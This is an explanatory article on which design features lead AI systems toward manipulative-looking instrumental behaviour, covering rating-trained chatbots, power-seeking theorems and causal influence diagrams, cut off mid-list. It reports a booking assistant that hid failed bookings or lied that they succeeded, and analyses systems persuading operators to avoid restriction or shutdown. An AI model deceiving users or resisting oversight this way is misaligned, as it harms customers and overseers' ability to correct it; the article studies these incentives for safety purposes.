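# Which design features of AI systems favour manipulative-looking instrumental behaviour?

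## What is manipulative-looking instrumental behaviour, and which parts of an AI system count as its architecture?

Manipulative-looking instrumental behaviour is conduct by an AI system that looks like manipulation and occurs because it helps bring about something else. For example, the system may flatter a person, hide an awkward fact, play on a worry or press for a decision because this helps it get a good rating or finish a task. Researchers study such behaviour mainly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Whether it is actually manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers have not agreed on.

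Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to book a flight to New York, and the booking tool returns an error that the customer cannot see. The honest reply would be that the booking failed, but the chatbot asks, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the customer decides not to go, the chatbot can avoid mentioning the error. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports replies of this kind from a model trained on ratings from simulated customers, who tended to give it lower ratings when it admitted a failure.

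The remark about the weather is a means. Philosophers distinguish final goods, which people value as ends, from instrumental goods, which they value as means. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) separates this distinction from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. For the customer, the ticket is instrumental and the visit is the end. The word "end" needs more caution when applied to the chatbot, since a program need not want anything. The training pushed up the customer's rating and placed no value on a customer staying at home as such. Steering customers away from the trip was rewarded only because it protected the rating, and in that sense the steering is instrumental.

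### Persuasion, deception and coercion

In an influential account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Persuasion and coercion are both open. Persuasion offers reasons that the other person can weigh, while coercion narrows the options until only one sensible choice remains. A chatbot that withheld a refund until the customer gave it five stars would be coercing the customer, who would know it. There is little evidence on coercion by AI systems, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that the literature has discussed it in hypothetical terms and seldom tested it.

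Deception means causing someone to believe something that the deceiver takes to be false, and most writers on AI treat it as one kind of manipulation. The model that Williams and colleagues trained also learned to announce that failed bookings had gone through, which is plain deception. The weather question is harder to classify, because it may contain nothing false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a close parallel, in which a person who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. A check for false statements would catch the lie about the booking but miss the weather question. If the chatbot had written that the booking system was down and that, separately, a storm was on its way, the same fact about the weather would have been ordinary persuasion, because the customer would have known more about why the subject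 had come up.

Not everyone accepts that manipulation must be hidden. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), sorts the main theories into three families: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Pressure is a problem for the hidden-influence view because it can be open. A teenager who nags for a new phone conceals nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is happening. Susser and colleagues reply that people who tempt or guilt others openly have usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. This reply is fairly plausible for guilt trips but weak for nagging, which involves no strategy to hide.

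Michael Klenk, whose view Noggle also covers, places the fault instead in the manipulator's carelessness about whether the method of influence shows the other person any real reason to act. This account fits a chatbot trained on ratings better than one that requires the manipulator to plot, although it still attributes an attitude to the manipulator. Other philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions will fit every case. Recent papers on AI tend to qualify their definitions accordingly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as "often" operating covertly, by obscuring intentions or by using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to bypass deliberation.

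### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which notions of manipulation vary, without trying to settle the definition. The axes are incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and the paper describes the problems that arise in measuring each.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the error score, that the system receives in training. The booking assistant had one because admitting failure lowered its ratings. A system may not act on an incentive, because training stops too early, the model is too weak to find the behaviour, or it settles on another habit that scores nearly as well. In principle, a network with random settings could also produce highly skilled manipulation that nothing had encouraged, though the chance is vanishingly small.

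Carroll and colleagues use *intent* to mean that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this is not a claim about machine minds and does not excuse the designers. It is unclear whether the booking case involves intent. The question about the weather reads the same whether the model worked out that a customer who gives up will stop asking about the ticket, or training had made such sentences likely after an error message, so telling these apart takes experiments on the model.

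*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The customer's case scores high because the customer does not know that the booking failed or what the question is for. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be unaware of a system's decision procedure, of its training, or even that a system is operating, and they see no general answer to which kind of ignorance matters. If ignorance of the training were enough, almost everything a chatbot writes to an ordinary customer would be covert.

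*Harm* is the most contentious of the four. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By that test, a customer whose trip is cancelled may be better off if she avoids a miserable weekend in a snowstorm, but not if she misses her sister's wedding. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, which manipulation always involves on their definition. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The law may be concerned mainly with outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as banning subliminal and exploitative techniques only where these cause or are likely to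 cause significant harm, and a cancelled trip would be unlikely to qualify.

The weather question therefore scores high on incentive and covertness, but its harm is uncertain and the intent behind it is unknown. The false announcement that the flight is booked is more harmful, because the customer turns up at the airport without a seat. A tutoring program that picks mathematics exercises has a strong incentive to change what its pupils believe, but that is its purpose, and the pupils may well have asked to be taught.

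A model can also produce a good deal of manipulative language with little effect. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India take part in experiments on public policy, money or health. About a third read information cards. The others talked to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given the covert goal of moving the person towards one side of a question. In one version, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other, they gave no such instruction and forbade it to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one such cue in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Yet on policy questions the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or acted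 on the topic. In finance and health, the model instructed to use the cues was more effective on one measure each. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, and maligning other groups with more, though the researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made.

"Manipulative-looking" is therefore the more careful term, because it describes the form of the behaviour and leaves its cause to be investigated. A definition that requires intent is hard to apply, since there is no agreed way to measure intent. Carroll and colleagues note that without this requirement, the definition would include a covert and harmful action that a system took once, by accident, while trying things out in training.

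### The parts of the system

In machine learning, "architecture" usually refers to how many layers a neural network has and how they connect, but the customer in the example interacts with much more than a network.

An AI system is built on a pretrained model, a network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, adjusting it whenever its predictions are off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after this stage, in post-training. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The source of the score, called the *reward*, is a design decision. A program can check whether code runs, another model can grade an essay, or people can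 say which answers they like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgements to build a reward function, a stand-in for human approval, and then train the model to score well on it. The judges are usually paid annotators, but Williams and colleagues describe growing interest in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of ordinary users, which cost the company nothing.

Whoever deploys the model adds further parts. The *system prompt* contains standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The *scaffold* is the software that feeds the model prompts, runs it repeatedly and passes its output to *tools* such as a search engine or a booking service. *Memory* carries notes about a user from one conversation to the next. *Permissions* determine what the system may do without asking. A model that works through many steps using tools, with limited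 human direction, is an *agent*. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a deployed agent may combine a base model, an orchestration framework (roughly, the scaffold), plugins, a document retrieval system, user-specific memory and sub-agents, with different people responsible for different pieces. They add that a human supervisor may see only the final output, as the customer with the failed booking did, when the events that mattered happened earlier, in a tool call.

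Architecture here means the whole of this design, from the training signal to the permissions, because a definition limited to the network would miss too much. Akbulut and colleagues more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues by rewriting the instructions given to the same network. In the booking case, the ratings supplied the incentive, but the concealment came from an interface that hid tool calls. If customers had seen the error message, the sudden change of subject to New York's weather would not have fooled them.

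### Reward, planning and imitation

The same sentence can reach the customer in at least three ways, which correspond to the sources of manipulation in language models that Carroll and colleagues identify.

Training may have rewarded the behaviour. A model tries out many replies, people rate some of them highly for bad reasons, and those replies become habits without the model needing any foresight. Carroll and colleagues mention the authoritative tone that language models often take even when they are wrong. Models may have learned this tone because it won over the people grading their answers.

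Or the model may *work it out* while pursuing a goal. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and capture territory. Misleading a rival is often a good move, so a system trying to win has a reason to do it even if nobody rewarded that particular lie. An agent instructed to keep customer satisfaction high could reason its way to the weather question as soon as it is deployed.

Finally, the model may be *imitating*. Novels and internet posts are full of guilt trips and sly changes of subject, and developers find them hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. A model that has learned to continue text may produce an evasive clerk because evasive clerks usually follow failed bookings in its training data. Copying such passages does lower the model's prediction error, which counts as an incentive on the broad definition above. But the error score depends only on how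 well the model matches the text, so the influence on a reader plays no part in producing the behaviour.

Steering is instrumental when it occurs because of its effects. The model may steer because doing so raised its score in training, or because it predicts that steering will achieve something. Steering that the model imitates looks the same but doesn't occur because of its effects.

It also explains why a design change can work in one system and fail in another. If a company stops training on customers' ratings, it removes the reward for dodging bad news, but the model keeps whatever it picked up from novels, and a system prompt that demands high satisfaction scores could still lead it to plan the same evasion. Cleaning the pretraining text addresses imitation but leaves rewarded habits and planning untouched. Letting customers see the tool calls should weaken planned evasion, and also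 the rewarded habit if the calls are visible during training, because in both cases the evasion works only while the error stays hidden. It may not affect imitation, which doesn't depend on what the evasion achieves.

Most real cases are mixed, including that of the booking assistant. The error messages in that experiment ended with a line telling the model not to suggest the purchase after an error. A model that follows instructions literally might take this as a reason to talk the customer out of buying, so the steering may be partly due to unclear instructions. The line cannot fully explain the steering, because it was there from the start, when the model still behaved almost entirely well in the booking task, and the steering grew with training on the ratings. But it may have made this evasion easier for the model to discover than others.

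## Why would a system pursuing some other goal come to influence people?

Customers' ratings rewarded the booking assistant for steering them, but a system could also come to influence people through planning, even if its goal has nothing to do with them. The standard explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals, so a system may take those steps whatever its goal is. The work that developed this idea was about future machines more capable than any person, and mainly about survival and resources. Applying it to manipulation requires an extra premise about who controls the system's survival and resources.

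### From chess to the off switch

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their builders explicitly counteracted them. He called these tendencies drives. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a robot that plays chess, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The robot chooses the actions that it expects to win it the most games.
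2. If someone switches the robot off, it wins no more games.
3. The robot can foresee this and can do something to prevent it.
4. Preventing it is therefore part of the robot's best plan, unless prevention costs more games than it saves.
5. Hardly any of this depends on chess, so the same holds for most other goals.

Omohundro's talk omits the proviso about cost, which critics have since emphasised. The rest of the argument is simple enough that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends, as Omohundro reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The robot needs only a goal and the ability to recognise that it will not achieve that goal if it is inactive; it does not need to fear death. A similar argument applies to resources, since more time, energy and matter make almost any goal easier to achieve.

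The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" for these because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in their tax returns for instrumental reasons, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

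The first step, that the robot consistently picks whatever serves its goal best, needs support, and Omohundro offers an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and other people can exploit such inconsistencies for money. He therefore expects self-improving systems to remove their inconsistencies until they behave as if they were maximising a single score, their *utility*. Bostrom is more doubtful, because an agent that seldom meets anyone who would exploit it loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and becoming more coherent takes effort.

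### People as means

People can switch an AI system off. They also grant its permissions, pay for its computing time and decide whether to retrain it, and their decisions depend partly on what they hear. If staying switched on helps a chess program win games, then so does a message that persuades its operator to leave it on. A weak system may have no other way to stay on. A chess program on someone else's server cannot physically stop anyone from switching it off, but it can tell the operator that the tournament is about to start.

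Omohundro expected capable systems to treat any barrier to a useful change as a problem to work around. He was thinking of operating-system locks, but a person whose approval is required is also a barrier. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might threaten an agent's plans and are certainly physical resources, though he is thinking of an agent eliminating people rather than persuading them.

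Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an everyday example. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that if any one suggested a topping, the others would go along with it. Each friend then has complete power over the pizza. Power in this sense can consist entirely in how other people would respond, so a system could gain it just by making the people around it more compliant.

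The same reasoning can favour honesty. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if others cannot trust it, and so may have an instrumental reason to become the kind of agent that keeps its word, and to let others verify this. A system that works with the same people for years might do best by being reliable. But an agent that cooperates only to further its goal will stop when cooperation no longer helps, and Bostrom warns against relying on such instrumental reasons to keep a very capable system safe.

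### How many goals favour keeping options open?

Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to make the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" exact in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021). They model an agent's surroundings as a finite *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards weighted by a discount rate.

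A state's power is roughly how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many possible goals. The formal definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the best total that the agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, γ is the discount rate and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out what the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A dead end that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

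"Most goals" needs a definition too. Shuffling any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces a set that Turner and colleagues call an *orbit*. An action is better for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative.

The proof matches reward functions that favour one choice with reward functions that favour the other. Suppose that going right leads to a copy of every state that going left leads to, plus some extra states. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies produces a reward function that makes right better. Left is therefore better under at most half of the reward functions, and the extra states on the right can lower that share further.

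Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. A deactivated agent stays in that state, while a running agent can usually settle in any of several others. If the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

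Real systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes qualifies, even one that often chooses badly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses this condition to extend the theory to learned policies, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. A chatbot hard-wired to accept every restriction would not be retargetable in this respect, because no change of goal would make it resist.

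### An operator with a restriction

Suppose an operator is about to put a system into a restricted mode. If the system accepts, only one final outcome, A, remains. If it talks the operator out of the restriction, it can choose among three others, B, C and D. We don't know the system's goal, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best outcome is A with probability 1/4 and one that requires persuading the operator with probability 3/4.

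Shuffling four different numbers among the four outcomes gives the same answer, because 18 of the 24 possible arrangements put the largest number on B, C or D. If n outcomes require persuasion and one does not, the probability that the largest number falls on an outcome that requires persuasion is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

That result is sensitive to the details, although it looks strong. The table gives the probability that persuading is strictly better than accepting. The draws are uniform between 0 and 1 unless the table states other values.

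| Change to the example | Persuading is better |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| B, C and D always share the same value | 50% |
| Chance, not the system, picks among B, C and D | 50% |
| One outcome, at random, is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 75% |
| One outcome, at random, is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 25% |
| Persuading costs 0.1 | 65% |
| Persuading costs 0.25 | 50% |
| Persuading costs 0.5 | 27% |

The extra outcomes that persuasion makes available favour it only if the system's goal values them differently and the system can choose among them afterwards. A system that summarises documents may do equally well on any of three servers, so the three count as one outcome. If chance decides which outcome occurs, persuasion offers the average of three randomly drawn values instead of a single such value, and neither is more likely to be higher.

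The rows with values of 0 and 1 follow Tarsney's distinction between agents that are hard to please and agents that are easy to please. Losing options is serious for a system that cares about a single outcome. A system that would be content with any outcome but one has a 75% chance of not being harmed by the restriction at all, and in that case even the slightest downside to arguing would make accepting the restriction the better choice.

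With uniform draws, if trying to persuade subtracts c from the value the system obtains, persuading is the better choice with probability 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. The subtraction might reflect time, the risk that the operator notices, or a penalty that training has attached to pressuring people. Training the system to value accepting restrictions has the same effect, since adding c to the value of A is equivalent to subtracting c from the value of persuading. Attempts can also fail. If failure leaves the restriction in place, an attempt is worthwhile when the possible gain multiplied by the chance of success exceeds c. With c = 0.1 and even odds of success, persuading is the better choice with a probability of 55%.

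### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some members of an orbit (the reward functions made by shuffling the same rewards among outcomes) are more likely to arise in practice than others. They argue, however, that it may still be hard to find the members that do not encourage bad forms of power-seeking. That concern is fair, but it is about how well training works, which the theorems do not address. A trained language model is the product of one particular process, may not have anything as tidy as a reward function over outcomes, and is certainly not an optimal planner.

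Retargetability weakens the second assumption but doesn't remove it, because one would still have to show that a real training process can be redirected in the required way. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that such theorems do little to support fears of catastrophe.

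The argument has a more basic gap when it is applied to manipulation. "Talks the operator out of it" covers very different conversations. The operator may have proposed the restriction in the mistaken belief that the disk is full, and the system may simply report that it is half empty. Or the system may invent an emergency. Suppose that either message could work and would then lead to the same choice among B, C and D. The outcomes would be equally valuable, so the choice between honesty and deception would depend entirely on the drawbacks of each and its chances of success. The theorems don't address either factor. They support the claim that many goals favour avoiding a restriction, but an argument that those goals also favour manipulation has to explain why the honest route would do worse.

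### Useful to have, or rational to pursue?

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the convergence argument confuses what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their ends, but most of them sensibly do not try to become one because trying takes years and usually fails. People who argue that a system "has an incentive" to gain power often show that power would be useful to the system, then assume that the system would pursue it.

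A common reply is that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a very capable system. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent does not want, so this reply tacitly assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems logically right. Still, a language model can write a persuasive paragraph in seconds, and if neither its goal nor its training counts against doing so, there are not many drawbacks left. Gallow's objection is therefore stronger when the reply is applied to seizing a data centre than when it is applied to writing a misleading sentence.

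Gallow also tests the thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, the desires are equally likely to favour either. Some biases appear when there are more options or a series of decisions. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, often towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The last bias produces the 3/4 in the operator example. Gallow illustrates it with an agent that can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. An agent with random desires will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to beat all the later ones.

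But a preference for having later choices does not always favour survival. Gallow imagines a game in which the safe option ends the game at once, while playing Russian roulette and surviving leads to the same choice again. All else equal, the random agent is biased towards playing roulette. The preference for certainty may even count against manipulation, since a plan that depends on people's unpredictable reactions leaves a lot to chance. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that finding out what AI systems will want takes empirical work. Convergence arguments also first need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that the existing accounts do not yield the dangerous conclusion.

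Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* open to it, where a lottery is a set of probabilities over final outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers every lottery the other does and more. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some loss or risk to get there. The operator example meets the weaker condition if the system could still ask for the restriction later. Persuading the operator then removes no options, and if it also takes no resources, the system does no worse by it, whatever its goal.

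Most real choices rule out some options, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and also predict what a random agent will do. The agent's choice can depend on whether it is easy or hard to please. He thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less useful in a crowded world where seeking power is risky. A chatbot trying to avoid one restriction is clearly in the second situation, so Tarsney's positive result lends little support to predictions about it. He also suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be directly attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain. But we do know something about today's assistants, because their developers try to train them to be averse to seeking power.

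A different kind of objection concerns what instrumental goals are. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats AI systems as artefacts, whose ends come from outside through design, training and use. Wood has no tendency to become a bed, but once a carpenter decides to make one, the bed has to be stable and roughly level. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity*, meaning that certain conditions must hold if the end is to be achieved. Fourie argues that resource acquisition can become necessary in the same way when designers give a system a long-running end in an environment where resources are scarce. Other behaviour that looks instrumental arises by accident, when a training set, a user's request and a deployment setting happen to combine. Aristotle's example of such an accident is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who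 owes him money.

Fourie concludes that instrumental goals should be managed as features rather than eliminated as bugs. An advantage of his account is that it explains purposeful-looking behaviour without crediting the machine with desires. But "necessity" is too strong a word for most manipulation. A house needs some kind of building material, but a system facing a restriction can often explain itself, offer a compromise or accept the restriction. The contrast between managing and eliminating is also less sharp than it sounds. Fourie proposes limiting what systems can do and shortening their planning horizons, and both would eliminate some instrumental goals by removing the conditions that make them necessary.

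### What the design has to supply

The argument applies only to systems with certain features, which are largely up to the designer. One is a goal that extends into the future, which is where Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts. A chatbot whose task ends with its reply gains nothing by avoiding a restriction that starts tomorrow. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

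Bostrom thinks that a rational agent usually has a reason to protect its present goal, since it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it has. The dispute may matter less for deployed systems than it seems, because a scaffold can keep the goal in place by repeating it in every prompt.

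The system also needs foresight. It has to recognise that a message now can affect an operator's later decision, and that the decision can affect its goal. It must not discount the future so heavily that these later effects don't influence its choice. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise such connections more often. Trial and error in training can replace foresight, as it may have done for the booking assistant.

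Finally, the system must be able to affect people whose decisions matter to its goal. An assistant that writes to the person who sets its permissions has this opportunity, unlike a program that sends its proofs straight to an automatic checker. Whether current models take advantage of it is an empirical question.

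## How can an incentive to influence people be read off a system's design?

One way to find such an incentive is to draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of a system's decisions, the things they affect and the score the system is supposed to maximise. If a route from the decisions to the score runs through a person's beliefs or feelings, the design may give the system an incentive to influence that person. Drawing the graph requires no access to the inside of the network, so designers can compare versions of a system before they build any of them. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts how researchers have used these diagrams to study systems that tamper with their own rewards, recommenders that polarise their users, and what it means for an AI system to be honest or manipulative.

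### Drawing a recommender

The main example in this literature is a program that chooses posts for a social media feed. The company wants clicks, but it does not want the program to get them by polarising users so that they click more predictably. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw this situation with three kinds of node:

- A *decision node*, usually a rectangle, represents what the system chooses. Here it is the posts.
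- A *utility node*, usually a diamond, represents the quantity to be maximised. Here it is clicks.
- *Chance nodes* represent everything else that matters. Here they are the user's original opinions, the program's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the feed.

An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses. Arrows cannot form a loop, and none can leave a utility node.

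In the recommender's diagram, an arrow runs from the original opinions to the program's model of them, and another runs from that model to the posts. The posts have arrows to the later opinions and to clicks. The original opinions also have an arrow to the later opinions, which have an arrow to clicks. No arrow runs from the posts to the original opinions, because a feed cannot change what someone thought before seeing it.

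### Instrumental control incentives

Suppose the program can show either a mixed feed, which leaves a user's opinions unchanged, or an angry feed, which hardens them. The table gives made-up numbers of clicks per day.

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed feed | 5 | 3 |
| Angry feed | 4 | 7 |

The mixed feed gets 5 clicks and the angry feed gets 7, so the angry feed is the better choice. If the user scrolled through the angry feed but kept the opinions that the mixed feed would have left her with, she would click only 4 times. The other 3 clicks come from the change in her opinions.

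Everitt and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X_d) | context] ≠ E[U | context]

Here U is the total utility, E is its average when the system follows the optimal policy, and the context is what the system observes before deciding. X_d is the value X would have under decision d. U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value and the system otherwise acts as it actually does. In the example, the two sides are 4 and 7.

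An instrumental control incentive can be an incentive to keep something as it is. If hardened users gave the angry feed only 4.5 clicks, the mixed feed would be the better choice. There would still be an instrumental control incentive on opinions, but it would favour leaving them alone, because hardening would reduce the mixed feed's clicks from 5 to 3. The definition also doesn't require covertness or harm, so it covers honest teaching as well as manipulation.

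Designers seldom have numbers like these, but they can often draw the diagram's arrows. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The user's later opinions meet this condition because the posts affect those opinions, which in turn affect clicks.

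If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal. The rest of the proof shows that whenever a path leads from the decision through X to the utility, some choice of numbers creates the incentive, for example by copying the decision's value along the path to the utility node.

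Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive therefore means only that the incentive is possible. A diagram can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one exists or how strong it is.

The path has to start at the decision because a system can't always bring about a change that would benefit it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but may have no way to make that happen. Likewise, the recommender might get more clicks if its users had started with different opinions, but it can't control what those opinions were.

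### Influence as a side effect

If the table showed a user with unchanged opinions clicking on the angry feed 6 times instead of 4, the angry feed would beat the mixed feed even if it had no effect on anyone's opinions. It would still harden them, but the program would choose it with or without that effect.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces the term *impact incentive* to cover such side effects. Applying it requires a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on opinions if every optimal policy moves them more than the threshold distance from where the baseline would have left them. The movement need not help the system's score. In a diagram, an impact incentive is possible whenever the decision has a path to the variable and a path to the utility, even if the two paths are separate.

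Carey also gives a definition of intent that separates the two versions of the example. A program intends to influence a variable if its chosen policy would not have beaten the alternative without that influence. In the first version, the user would give the angry feed only 4 clicks if her opinions stayed the same, fewer than the mixed feed's 5, so the program counts as intending to harden them. In the second, she would give the angry feed 6 clicks even with unchanged opinions, so the program does not count as intending the change. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because hardening her opinions brings a seventh click. One could in principle calculate intent in this sense, but doing so requires the numbers as well as the arrows.

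### Changing one part of the design at a time

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The later opinions then have no arrow to the utility node, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. There is still one on predicted clicks, which gives the program a reason to choose posts that the user likes. With the numbers in the table, the angry feed now scores 4 and the mixed feed 5, so the program switches to the mixed feed. If the angry feed scored 6, the program would keep showing it and opinions would still harden.

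The redesign works only if the predictions are about the original user. If developers train the predictor on people who have already scrolled through a feed of angry posts, its predictions will include the extra clicks that come from hardening. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw it by itself. Carey uses a slightly different reward, the clicks users would give if they had seen inert content that did not change their preferences. Nobody can observe those clicks for a user who has seen the feed, so a designer has to infer them, for example from gradual shifts in what people click on. The inference depends on assumptions about how opinions change.

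Another option is to remove the arrow from the posts to the user's opinions. This rules out both kinds of incentive, but it is hard to do because almost anything people read can affect them. The arrow is absent when a program sorts posts in an archive that nobody reads. It is also absent when a program trains only on records of past clicks, but it returns as soon as real people see the program's choices.

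The company could also reward something unrelated to the user, such as low bandwidth. The program would then have no instrumental control incentive on opinions, since opinions do not affect how much data a post uses. But short, angry text posts use less data than long videos, so the program might show more of them and harden users' opinions anyway. To rule out the impact incentive as well, the reward would have to be the same whatever the program showed. Every policy would then be optimal, so the reward would give the program no guidance.

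| Design | Instrumental control incentive on opinions | Impact incentive on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for actual clicks | Possible | Possible |
| Reward for clicks predicted from original opinions | No | Possible |
| Posts cannot affect opinions | No | No |
| Reward for low bandwidth | No | Possible |
| Same reward whatever the program shows | No | No |

The same exercise is useful for the booking assistant that asked about New York's weather. Its reply affected what the customer believed, and her beliefs affected the rating, so the design admitted an instrumental control incentive on her beliefs. Suppose the company replaces her rating with a program that checks whether any booking requests are still open. The path would then run through her wishes, because if the assistant talked her out of the trip, she would withdraw her request, which would close it. A checker that compared the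 airline's records with her original request would remove the path. Showing customers the error messages would weaken the incentive but leave the path in place, so a diagram of arrows would not show the change.

### Path-specific objectives

Rewarding predicted clicks is one case of a more general method that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action could easily do harm there. Users' political opinions are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which opinions its recommender should encourage. The method is to train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

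The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a default action, and estimate what the delicate part would be like if the system took it.
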